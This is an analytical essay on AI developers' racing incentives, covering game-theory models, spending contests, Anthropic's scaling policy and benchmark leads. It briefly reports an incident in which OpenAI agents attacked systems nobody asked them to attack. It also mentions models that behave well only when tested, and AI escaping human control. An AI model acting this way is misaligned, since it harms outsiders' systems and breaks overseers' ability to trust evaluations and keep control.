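The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Suppose π is 80%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 300. Leading is better than following if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks only if AGI is worth more than 87.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 50, for example, the leader deploys despite an expected loss of 30, because following would mean an expected loss of 60. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad raises the top of the region from 87.5 to 762.5 and leaves the bottom at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a side that holds its fire can expect to survive, so it has more reason to wait if war would be more destructive.

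The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that waiting does not reduce the risk at all, because the player's rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, players decide beforehand whether to race, and a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. In the two-company game, joining the race added 5 points of risk, which was enough for the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe to stop the race.

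Tan also considers players who think they are more careful than their rivals. This gives each player an extra reason to go first, a "saviour premium" equal to *D* multiplied by the difference in safety. If a company thinks its AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, the premium is 30. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the company would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. The leaders who most fear catastrophe and most trust themselves therefore have the strongest motive to hurry. Their reasoning is valid, but it depends on the flattering belief that they are more careful than their rivals.

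The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful result by letting companies slow down, watch each other and speed up again. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of it. A disaster would end both companies' profits for good. Whether they race depends on how the rate of disaster along the racing path compares with two cutoffs:

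lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top racing speed, α is the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β is the rate at which they shrink as its rival advances. When both companies race, each gains α from its own extra progress and loses β to its rival's, so racing together is more profitable than pacing together only if the danger is below the lower cutoff. If its rival will race regardless, a company loses β either way. Slowing down would cost it the full α, so it will slow down alone only if the danger exceeds the upper cutoff.

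If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, companies that start level cannot sustain restraint. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not. Between the cutoffs, two well-informed companies may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed, a small loss but enough to deter a company that maximises profit.

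Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, as does anything else that raises *g*, so safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint would be easier if companies counted any of society's losses. This makes real developers harder to defend, because under the model they have two reasons to pace if the danger is high and their leaders care about the public. They could reply that AI is already far ahead of safety, in which case waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up so much that even companies prepared to pace would race. Nobody has measured the model's quantities for the real industry, so the theory can't be used to tell which range the industry is in.

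In a third set-up, from Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), two firms can each release an AI product early or test it first. As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience. When the risk is higher still, neither releases early. In some cases both firms would be willing to wait, but each releases because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". The fear is accurate, since the rival is about to release, even though the phrase suggests a bias. The model also assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption suits faulty software much better than a loss of control over AI.

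### Trust and what rivals can see

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would too. Hassabis thought he would. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange and examines how much of the difficulty comes from poor information and how much from distrust.

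In that model, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that is certain to end in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring helps if it is fast enough, but a moderate improvement can backfire, because a company that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going and let the rival stop first.

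Monitoring is especially hard because AI companies can keep their best models to themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it. When the danger is in the middle range, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build a big lead before anyone notices. Above the upper cutoff, companies can sustain pacing however long the delay, because the danger alone deters cheating.

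Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect. With two teams, and μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn their own capabilities, and is also 67% when they learn each other's. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. But the teams in that model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint or respond to its cheating. Real companies make these decisions repeatedly, which is a reason to give more weight to the later models. The earlier result still suggests that publishing a leaderboard could increase the risk when nobody has agreed to slow down.

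### How strongly each incentive pushes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the separate pressures. Gan models three developers taking AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the main scenario, they devote 50%, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The duration and the risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates for any real company.

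Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate. Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a developer to accept it, measured in points of cumulative hazard. Each point is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe for a world that has survived so far. If all three developers followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would accept a month's delay that removed 0.25 points, which compensates them for receiving their profits later. A developer that decides alone ignores the losses its two rivals would suffer in a catastrophe, which adds 0.5 points to the reduction it requires. Its wish to take the prize from them adds another 7.5. A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least about 8.3 points, 33 times what the common rule would require.

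Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. This benchmark counts only the developers' own stakes, so even if they had no concern for the public, they would do better by going far more slowly together.

Gan then removes the contest for the prize to see how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. The amount depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after the other pressure, each developer's disregard for its rivals' losses. The two pressures magnify each other, because a developer that ignores most of the harm gives more weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

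| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Gap closed by ending the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by ending the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The contest therefore explains more of the gap than the disregard for rivals' losses only if AI is very dangerous. If the risk is 25%, the disregard explains more on average.

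Research and risk also rise with the number of competitors in this model. Research takes 11% of computing power with two developers, 50% with three and 95%, the maximum allowed, with four. The risk rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Publishing every discovery immediately would in theory slow developers to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. Audits of safety work, like those that six AI and chip companies agreed to at the White House in September 2026, would not slow the race in the model, because they leave each developer free to choose its speed.

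Gan's figures only partly support the claim, often made by developers, that a company which slowed down alone would achieve nothing. If one developer adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point cut is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve, but a leader who cared mainly about the public might think it worth losing the race for.

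### Paying to compete, win or lose

Racing consumes money and reduces safety. Economists model this as an all-pay contest, in which the highest bidder wins the prize but "both players pay their total bids" (*Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, 2025). AI companies resemble these bidders because the company that comes second does not recover what it spent on chips and training.

Suppose two companies compete in this way for a prize worth 100 to each. Neither can safely settle on a fixed amount to spend, since a rival who knew it could spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, each company picks an amount at random between 0 and 100. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. *Search Contests* (2026) credits the general result to the economists Baye, Kovenock and de Vries. Half the time, the two companies together spend more than the prize is worth, although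 neither has made a mistake. Heavy losses across the AI industry would therefore be weak evidence that its leaders had lost their judgement.

Naudé and Dimitri (2019), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, apply this kind of contest to AGI and conclude that only the most competitive teams would take part, so the number of teams would stay small. That fits an industry with a handful of frontier developers. But the comparison exaggerates how much the losers lose, because a company that comes second in AI still has customers and can sell or rent out its data centres.

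Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have also defended their spending by arguing that investing too little in AI is a greater risk than investing too much. This can be sensible. If each unit of computing power a company lacks costs it three times as much as each unit it turns out not to need, it should build enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. It would then usually end up with spare capacity, so idle machines would not show that it had been reckless.

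Much of the loss from having too little capacity, however, comes from customers who go to a rival. The rival gains what the company loses, so the argument can be right for Google and for Meta without being right for the industry as a whole. Dubach concludes in *AI Capex Arms Race* that fear of competitors keeps companies spending even when returns are uncertain, and cites a projection that Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash left after investment) would fall by roughly 90% in 2026. Alphabet could survive such a year because it has other profitable businesses, but building too much is riskier for a company that depends on AI alone.

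Lyall's *The AI reckoning* reports an interview in which Amodei described that position. At the time, Anthropic expected revenue of only $8 billion to $10 billion for the year. One gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $50 billion, and a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so Anthropic had to order capacity long before it knew how many customers it would have. If it ordered too little, it would have to turn customers away, and if too much, it might be unable to pay. Amodei said Anthropic aimed to buy an amount it could afford even if business turned out worse than in nine out of ten scenarios.

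Anthropic's later accounts show that short-notice purchases of computing power pushed it into loss in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that it had been too cautious and ordered too little in advance. A clear-headed executive could learn from this to sign bigger contracts earlier, and those contracts would look much like the product of overconfidence.

In the same interview, Amodei was less charitable to some competitors, who he thought were taking unwise risks under competitive pressure and might be deluding themselves about how long their chips would keep their value. He had an interest in making Anthropic look prudent by comparison, but he was also well placed to judge the industry, and he thought ordinary incentives did not fully explain its spending. His criticism concerned financial risk, not the danger of AI.

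### Racing while asking for rules

The incentive explanation works best for leaders who race while asking for rules that would slow everyone down. In the two-company game, each company would pay up to 37.5 for an enforceable ban on racing but would keep racing until the ban took effect, so leaders who do both need not be hypocritical or confused. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that calls for industry-wide rules need not be motivated by public-minded restraint, since common limits reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. At the World Economic Forum, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause on condition that others joined it, as players in this game would.

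The explanation can also be tested. Like Larch, a company caught in such a game should welcome enforceable rules that bind its rivals too. If a company calls for rules in general but lobbies against any enforceable ones, bad incentives of this kind do not explain its behaviour.

But the models take the companies' beliefs as given. They show that a dangerous race can happen without bias, not that developers are unbiased. Their inputs include the size of the prize, the risk of catastrophe and the intentions of rivals, which a wish to race would lead someone to misjudge. In the two-company game, a company that put the joint risk at 25% when it was 35% would race by mistake, and would look the same from outside as a company whose 25% estimate was correct.

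Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Racing to Ruin* compares two rational companies that can see each other perfectly with an imaginary company that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. The rational companies never advance AI further than the mistaken one. In several versions of the model, they stop at nearly the same point, so an observer who knew only how far AI had advanced could not tell which kind of company had built it.

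Gan's calculation cannot separate the two explanations either. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then sets the pull of the prize at whatever strength would make that their best choice. When the risk is 75%, the prize has to add 7.5 points to the reduction in danger that a developer demands in return for a month's delay, but when the risk is 25%, it has to add only about 1 point. So if the true risk were 75% and developers had convinced themselves it was 25%, a much weaker pull would produce the same race, and the calculation would wrongly attribute to the prize the haste that came from underestimating the risk.

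Critics can explain any belief an executive might hold by citing financial motives, and economists can explain almost any race if they are free to choose the size of the prize. Incentives and bias may also work together. In Bénabou's model of group denial, people are most tempted to ignore bad news when they cannot escape the consequences of other people's mistakes. A company that expects to lose 37.5 by racing and 60 by stopping is in that position.

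## The view that building at the frontier is right on the merits

A developer that builds only because its rivals do would prefer everybody to slow down. Some people inside the companies instead defend building because they think it makes the world better off. Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, comes close to this position in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that a slowdown long enough to meet the old policy's strictest goals would not be a good idea "for Anthropic on the merits", and that the prisoner's dilemma does not fit today's industry. He thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that the evidence of danger is too ambiguous for a pause to persuade anyone else.

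Defenders of frontier development make four main arguments, about the harm of delay, authoritarian rivals, customers, and the example a careful company sets. The arguments depend on different facts, so one can be wrong without undermining the others.

### The cost of delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The prospect of such cures is a reason to build at the frontier only if AI will deliver them, slower development would postpone them, and the delay would not prevent enough harm to make up for it.

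Whether the last assumption holds depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, and that a catastrophe would kall all eight billion people alive. A year's delay would then mean 20 million more deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should refuse the delay. Amodei, who puts it at 10% to 25%, should accept if the delay would remove more than a fortieth of the lower figure. The case for delay is stronger if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. With estimates like Amodei's, the argument is a reason not to stop for long, but only a weak reason to match the speed of one's rivals.

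Drug approval is another bottleneck. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. That alone doesn't make delay less harmful, since a drug discovered a year late would still arrive a year late. But Amodei also expects AI to produce more candidate drugs than regulators can handle. Once there is a backlog, regulators could work through it during a year's pause in AI development, and patients would lose much less. Faster approvals, which Amodei favours, would bring cures sooner without making AI more dangerous. The medical argument against delay would weaken further if existing models could do most of the research, because scientists could keep using them while developers slowed work on the next generation.

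The value of a delay also depends on its timing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers could not have done much with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying the risks of misbehaviour in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Developers can learn much more from today's models, so he now expects an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly.

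This argument would look wrong if safety methods developed on 2023 models turned out to work on today's models. It also leaves out uses of a pause other than research. A pause in 2023 would have given legislators another year before dangerous models arrived, and Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act. One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, agrees that a short pause would not have been useful on its own, but would have supported one because they think it would have made later pauses much more likely.

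### If democracies hold back

Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 100 million geniuses, 10 million of whom could work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. An army without it, or even three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he concludes that a pause is undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

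This argument justifies haste only if an authoritarian state is trying to build such AI and is close enough to get there first, and only if democracies can build it without causing the catastrophe themselves. Evidence that China's official plans barely mention AGI weakens the case, although several Chinese companies do want to build it. Even if every premise holds, the argument supports keeping a lead rather than moving at any particular speed. A country two years ahead could spend one year on safety and still be first. The argument also gives Anthropic no reason to hurry to beat OpenAI, since both are American. A defender would have to add that competition at home keeps the country ahead.

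President Donald Trump holds a simpler version of this view. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted a need for some regulation, but said that winning would help address the risks and that people were warning of "things that won't happen". He also shares the hope behind the cost-of-delay argument. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

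Trump's version holds only if the danger is small. If a catastrophe would affect every country, the winner of the race would suffer it too, so strong evidence of danger would defeat his argument. Amodei's could still hold, provided that careful developers can make the danger much smaller.

The two governments' reactions to Amodei's essay also show how hard it is to judge a rival's motives. Trump called the proposed slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). They cannot both be right about which side a slowdown would favour.

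### Customers, profits and the right pace

Basu reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, summed up the market argument at the White House in September 2026 as "Safety is how trust is earned". If customers avoid unsafe products, a company that wants to make money has to make safe ones. The argument assumes that customers can recognise an unsafe product and the harm falls on them rather than on others.

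Competition can sometimes improve safety. In spring 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering, and Sam Altman promised some fixes that same day. *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (Adler, 2025) cites his promise as an example of competitive pressure improving safety. Consumers may also reward a company's principles. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* says that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused demands from the Pentagon. But those customers were responding to a public stand, which is much easier to judge than the safety of a model.

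A model that behaves well only when someone is testing it could sell very well. Customers may also care less about harm to outsiders than about harm to themselves. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) notes that in August 2026 OpenAI gave details of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage in such a case falls on the owners of those systems, who may not be OpenAI's customers.

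One participant in online debates about AI makes a broader defence, arguing that the pace that suits developers is not far from the pace that suits everyone. The participant grants that competition speeds AI up, but argues that export controls, tariffs and regulation slow it down, and that the politicians behind them get the credit while the whole world shares the losses. Developers also have their own reasons to be careful, on this view, because they would suffer in a catastrophe and profit from success.

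That last point is stronger than it may seem, because a company that would bear only 1% of the harm from AI but also receive only 1% of the benefit would weigh the two much as the public does. Competition changes this, because business taken from a rival is a gain for the company but not for the world. In the Larch example, the entire $10 billion prize was business taken from a rival.

As a test, the same writer suggested that developers would lobby for a general slowdown if they privately wanted one. At the time, they did not seem to be doing so. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did support a coordinated slowdown, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. This counts only moderately against the defence, because a public statement takes less effort than a lobbying campaign. Anthropic has gone further and drafted a bill, which leaked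 in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could reduce the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

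This justifies building at the frontier only if rivals copy practices that reduce the danger, and the reduction outweighs whatever the careful company adds to the race. Amodei admits there is a tension, because a leading company has more influence over others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the earlier two-company game, one developer racing alone created a 20% risk of catastrophe and two created 25%. A careful second company would therefore make the world safer by joining only if its example cut the joint risk by more than a fifth.

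The best evidence for the race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which listed dangerous capabilities that future models might have and the safeguards Anthropic would need for them. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies have also built filters against bioweapons requests, similar to those Anthropic switched on in May 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies with such frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises the policy's new version but still credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

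But these companies were also responding to the same outside pressures. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised the White House security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", as O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press. Eight more made commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Karnofsky also recalls that in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he developed and pitched the idea of a scaling policy with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the idea did not come from Anthropic alone.

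Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, which Adler considers slow for a race. Meta may have published it to meet a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta published its framework that month.

Timing and detail can help distinguish imitation from a shared cause. OpenAI's framework came before any of the laws, so legal duty cannot explain it, though a wish to head off regulation might. The White House pledge did not tie particular safeguards to particular capabilities, so companies that do this probably took the idea from Anthropic or METR. The bioweapons filters are a promising case of imitation because they inconvenience paying customers, but rivals may have added them because their own models were becoming dangerously good at biology.

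Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access, are a more recent case. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on September 12, 2026. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that frontier companies have promised employee-like access and that some have published principles for outside assessments. Other companies could have imitated Anthropic very quickly. But Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and Amodei's essay was partly a response to the same failures. The government was also scrutinising models more closely by May, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test theirs before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs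 with White House*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited both its own promise and the accord when the company gave a METR team access in October.

It is also unclear how much has spread. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

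The practices that companies have copied so far are mostly documents, tests and filters, which don't require them to slow down. Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like Anthropic's will lead any frontier developer to slow down much unilaterally. He hopes companies will adopt more safety measures that don't slow them down, since governments find it easier to require what developers already do. The race to the top could therefore make each model safer without slowing the race to build them. It also leaves what Adler calls the "adoption problem", which is that the world's safety depends on every relevant developer, including those that feel no pressure to copy anyone.

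Other companies can also follow a bad example. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though they welcome Anthropic's new promise to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

### When the right answer also pays

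All four arguments support building at or near the frontier, which is also how a developer makes money. Correct judgement would lead a developer there if the arguments are sound, but biased judgement would do so either way. The race to the top even makes commercial success part of the safety plan. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of the safety movement, listed nine complaints about Anthropic, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz records Amodei's reply that some of the nine were mistakes, but that the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier. If safety were impossible from second place, Anthropic could count almost any investment in speed as safety work. In his November essay, Amodei is more moderate and says the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

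A commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people could discuss the new policy at such length without mentioning that Amodei and Karnofsky stood to become very rich from Anthropic shares. The commenter attributed the omission to the forum's habit of judging arguments rather than the people who make them. That habit is reasonable because an argument that benefits the person making it may still be sound, just as some patients need an operation even though the surgeon earns more by operating.

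A financial interest makes someone's endorsement of an argument weaker evidence that the argument is true. Suppose an executive would endorse an argument 95 times in 100 if it were true and 90 times in 100 if it were false. An outsider who thought it had an even chance of being true should raise that to only about 51% after hearing the endorsement. The outsider can still check some premises directly, such as how long drug approval takes, what China's plans contain and when each company published its framework. It is much harder to check how dangerous the next model will be, or how much a careful developer reduces that danger. Outsiders depend heavily on the companies' judgement on those questions, so a bias there would matter most.

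Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to slow down or pause alone if it declared that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The new policy no longer implies an automatic pause, which should make it easier for Anthropic's staff to report danger honestly, but also means that development can continue after they report it.

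## Whether being first is worth what racers assume

A company that decides to race is relying on estimates of how large the prize is, how long a lead will last, how much danger one more racer adds, and what rivals would do if one company slowed down. Even modest errors in these estimates can lead it to the wrong decision.

### How much hangs on each estimate

In the two-company game used earlier, the winner earned 100, a catastrophe cost each company 300, and the danger was 20% with one racer and 25% with two. A company whose rival was racing expected to lose 37.5 by joining and 60 by staying out, so joining left it 22.5 better off. More generally, if the danger is 25% when both race,

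gain from joining = 0.375 × prize − 300 × danger added by joining

The 0.375 is the company's chance of winning a race that does not end in catastrophe.

With a prize of 100, joining the race is worthwhile only if the company adds less than 12.5 percentage points of danger. If it adds 15 points, the rival alone would create a 10% danger, so the company loses 30 by staying out and 37.5 by joining. An executive who thinks the company adds 5 points when it adds 15 will race by mistake, even if they estimate the total danger correctly.

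If joining does add only 5 points, racing is not worthwhile once the prize falls below 40. Between 40 and 75, a company would race if its rival did but would not start a race alone, because the prize would not make up for the 20% risk that a lone racer runs.

The length of the lead matters because it helps to determine the prize. Suppose that 100 is what a full year in front is worth, and that the money comes in evenly. A lead of less than about five months would then bring the prize below 40. (The scale is invented, but it makes the evidence on real leads easier to interpret.)

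In the original game, neither company could influence the other. Real companies watch each other, so suppose the rival will certainly race if the company does, but might hold back if the company holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is above 37.5%. If the chance is 50%, the company expects to lose 30 by holding back and 37.5 by racing.

### The case that racing harms the racer

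Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They write mainly about countries, and for much of the argument they accept that AGI may come soon and may give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an edge to dominate the world. People who believe this usually think that countries face a prisoner's dilemma and have to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that game and revise its payoffs. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

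| Outcome for one country | As advocates of racing see it | After the revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

One argument for placing a lower value on a two-sided race is that AGI could lead to disaster in several largely independent ways. AI might escape human control, or its owners might misuse it. A country that feared losing might start a preventive war. Many smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems that each do what their users ask. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions addresses only the risk of AI escaping control. The other dangers call for laws, treaties and public debate, which take more time than a race allows.

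Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower AI development would also slow safety research. But if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before developers replace it. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer that will not stop when a model fails them.

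Being the only country to race is worth less than racers assume, because a small lead may not bring dominance. A country might have to be fifteen levels of capability ahead rather than one. Its rivals could also steal its best model, train their own models on its answers, or sabotage the data centre that runs it. Mutual restraint is worth more than racers assume, because countries that hold back could cooperate on safety research and check that the others keep their promises.

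In the revised game, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets a payoff of 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to treat a rival that is certain to race. They think that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they doubted that a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries.

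That part of the argument is weaker for companies, whose rivals were clearly competing hard by late 2026. The argument may be stronger in other respects, because a company is mostly competing for customers rather than world domination and can stay in business if it comes second, yet a catastrophe would harm it as much as anyone. Still, the rankings in the table are unproven judgements. A reader who thinks a lone winner does better than a country in a successful partnership can put the 4 back above the 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

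### A model that leaves the numbers open

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, try to avoid taking sides. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, presents a "mathematically neutral" model of two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. Exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra risk of catastrophe. Two countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to come first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. Accelerating against a rival that holds back then pays if

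(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second 20, and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning. The left side comes to 20. If *c* is 15, both countries accelerate and both end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, although they may still race if they distrust each other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared belief in serious danger can make cooperation stable, but that countries also need ways to verify each other's actions. They do not estimate which case applies.

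The condition depends on how much more AGI is worth to the winner than to the runner-up, not on its total value. If AGI were worth 1,000 to the winner and 920 to the runner-up, the left side would still be 20. An executive who defends racing by listing everything AI could do for the world is therefore relying on its total value instead of this difference.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, and those perceptions drive their choices. If the true cost is 30 but both governments have persuaded themselves it is 15, they will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they could have kept an agreement. They would also be sincere in saying that no agreement could work.

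In this model a country always accelerates if its rival does, because a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among the model's limitations. Without it, the country's best choice depends, here too, on how much danger one more racer adds. If the second country's acceleration reduced its own payoff by more than another 20 in the example, it would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

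They also extend the model to include income before AGI arrives. Suppose each country chooses a fixed pace, the chance of AGI is 10% in each round, and *c* is 30. Restraint is worth 10 more than racing alone when AGI arrives, but on average nine rounds pass before then. If racing alone earns even 1.2 more than restraint in each of those rounds, it becomes the better choice. Companies that sell each new AI model face a similar incentive, so one that cared little about reaching AGI first could still race for next year's revenue.

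### How long leads have lasted

Public rankings are the best available evidence on the length of leads. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between then and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

If a year in front is worth 100, a seven-week lead is worth about 13, far below the 40 needed to make racing worthwhile in the two-company game. But a company can stay in front longer than any one of its models, because a model also loses first place when its own maker releases a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 then led for 98 more, so the company was in front for over six months.

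Who leads also depends on small differences. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by a fraction of a point on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. But The Decoder reported that Fable 5 led the best model from any other company by about five points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

First place continued to change hands in the autumn. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with 66 points, five ahead of its closest competitors from OpenAI and xAI. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, when only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). Twelve days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which put the company back in first place (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026).

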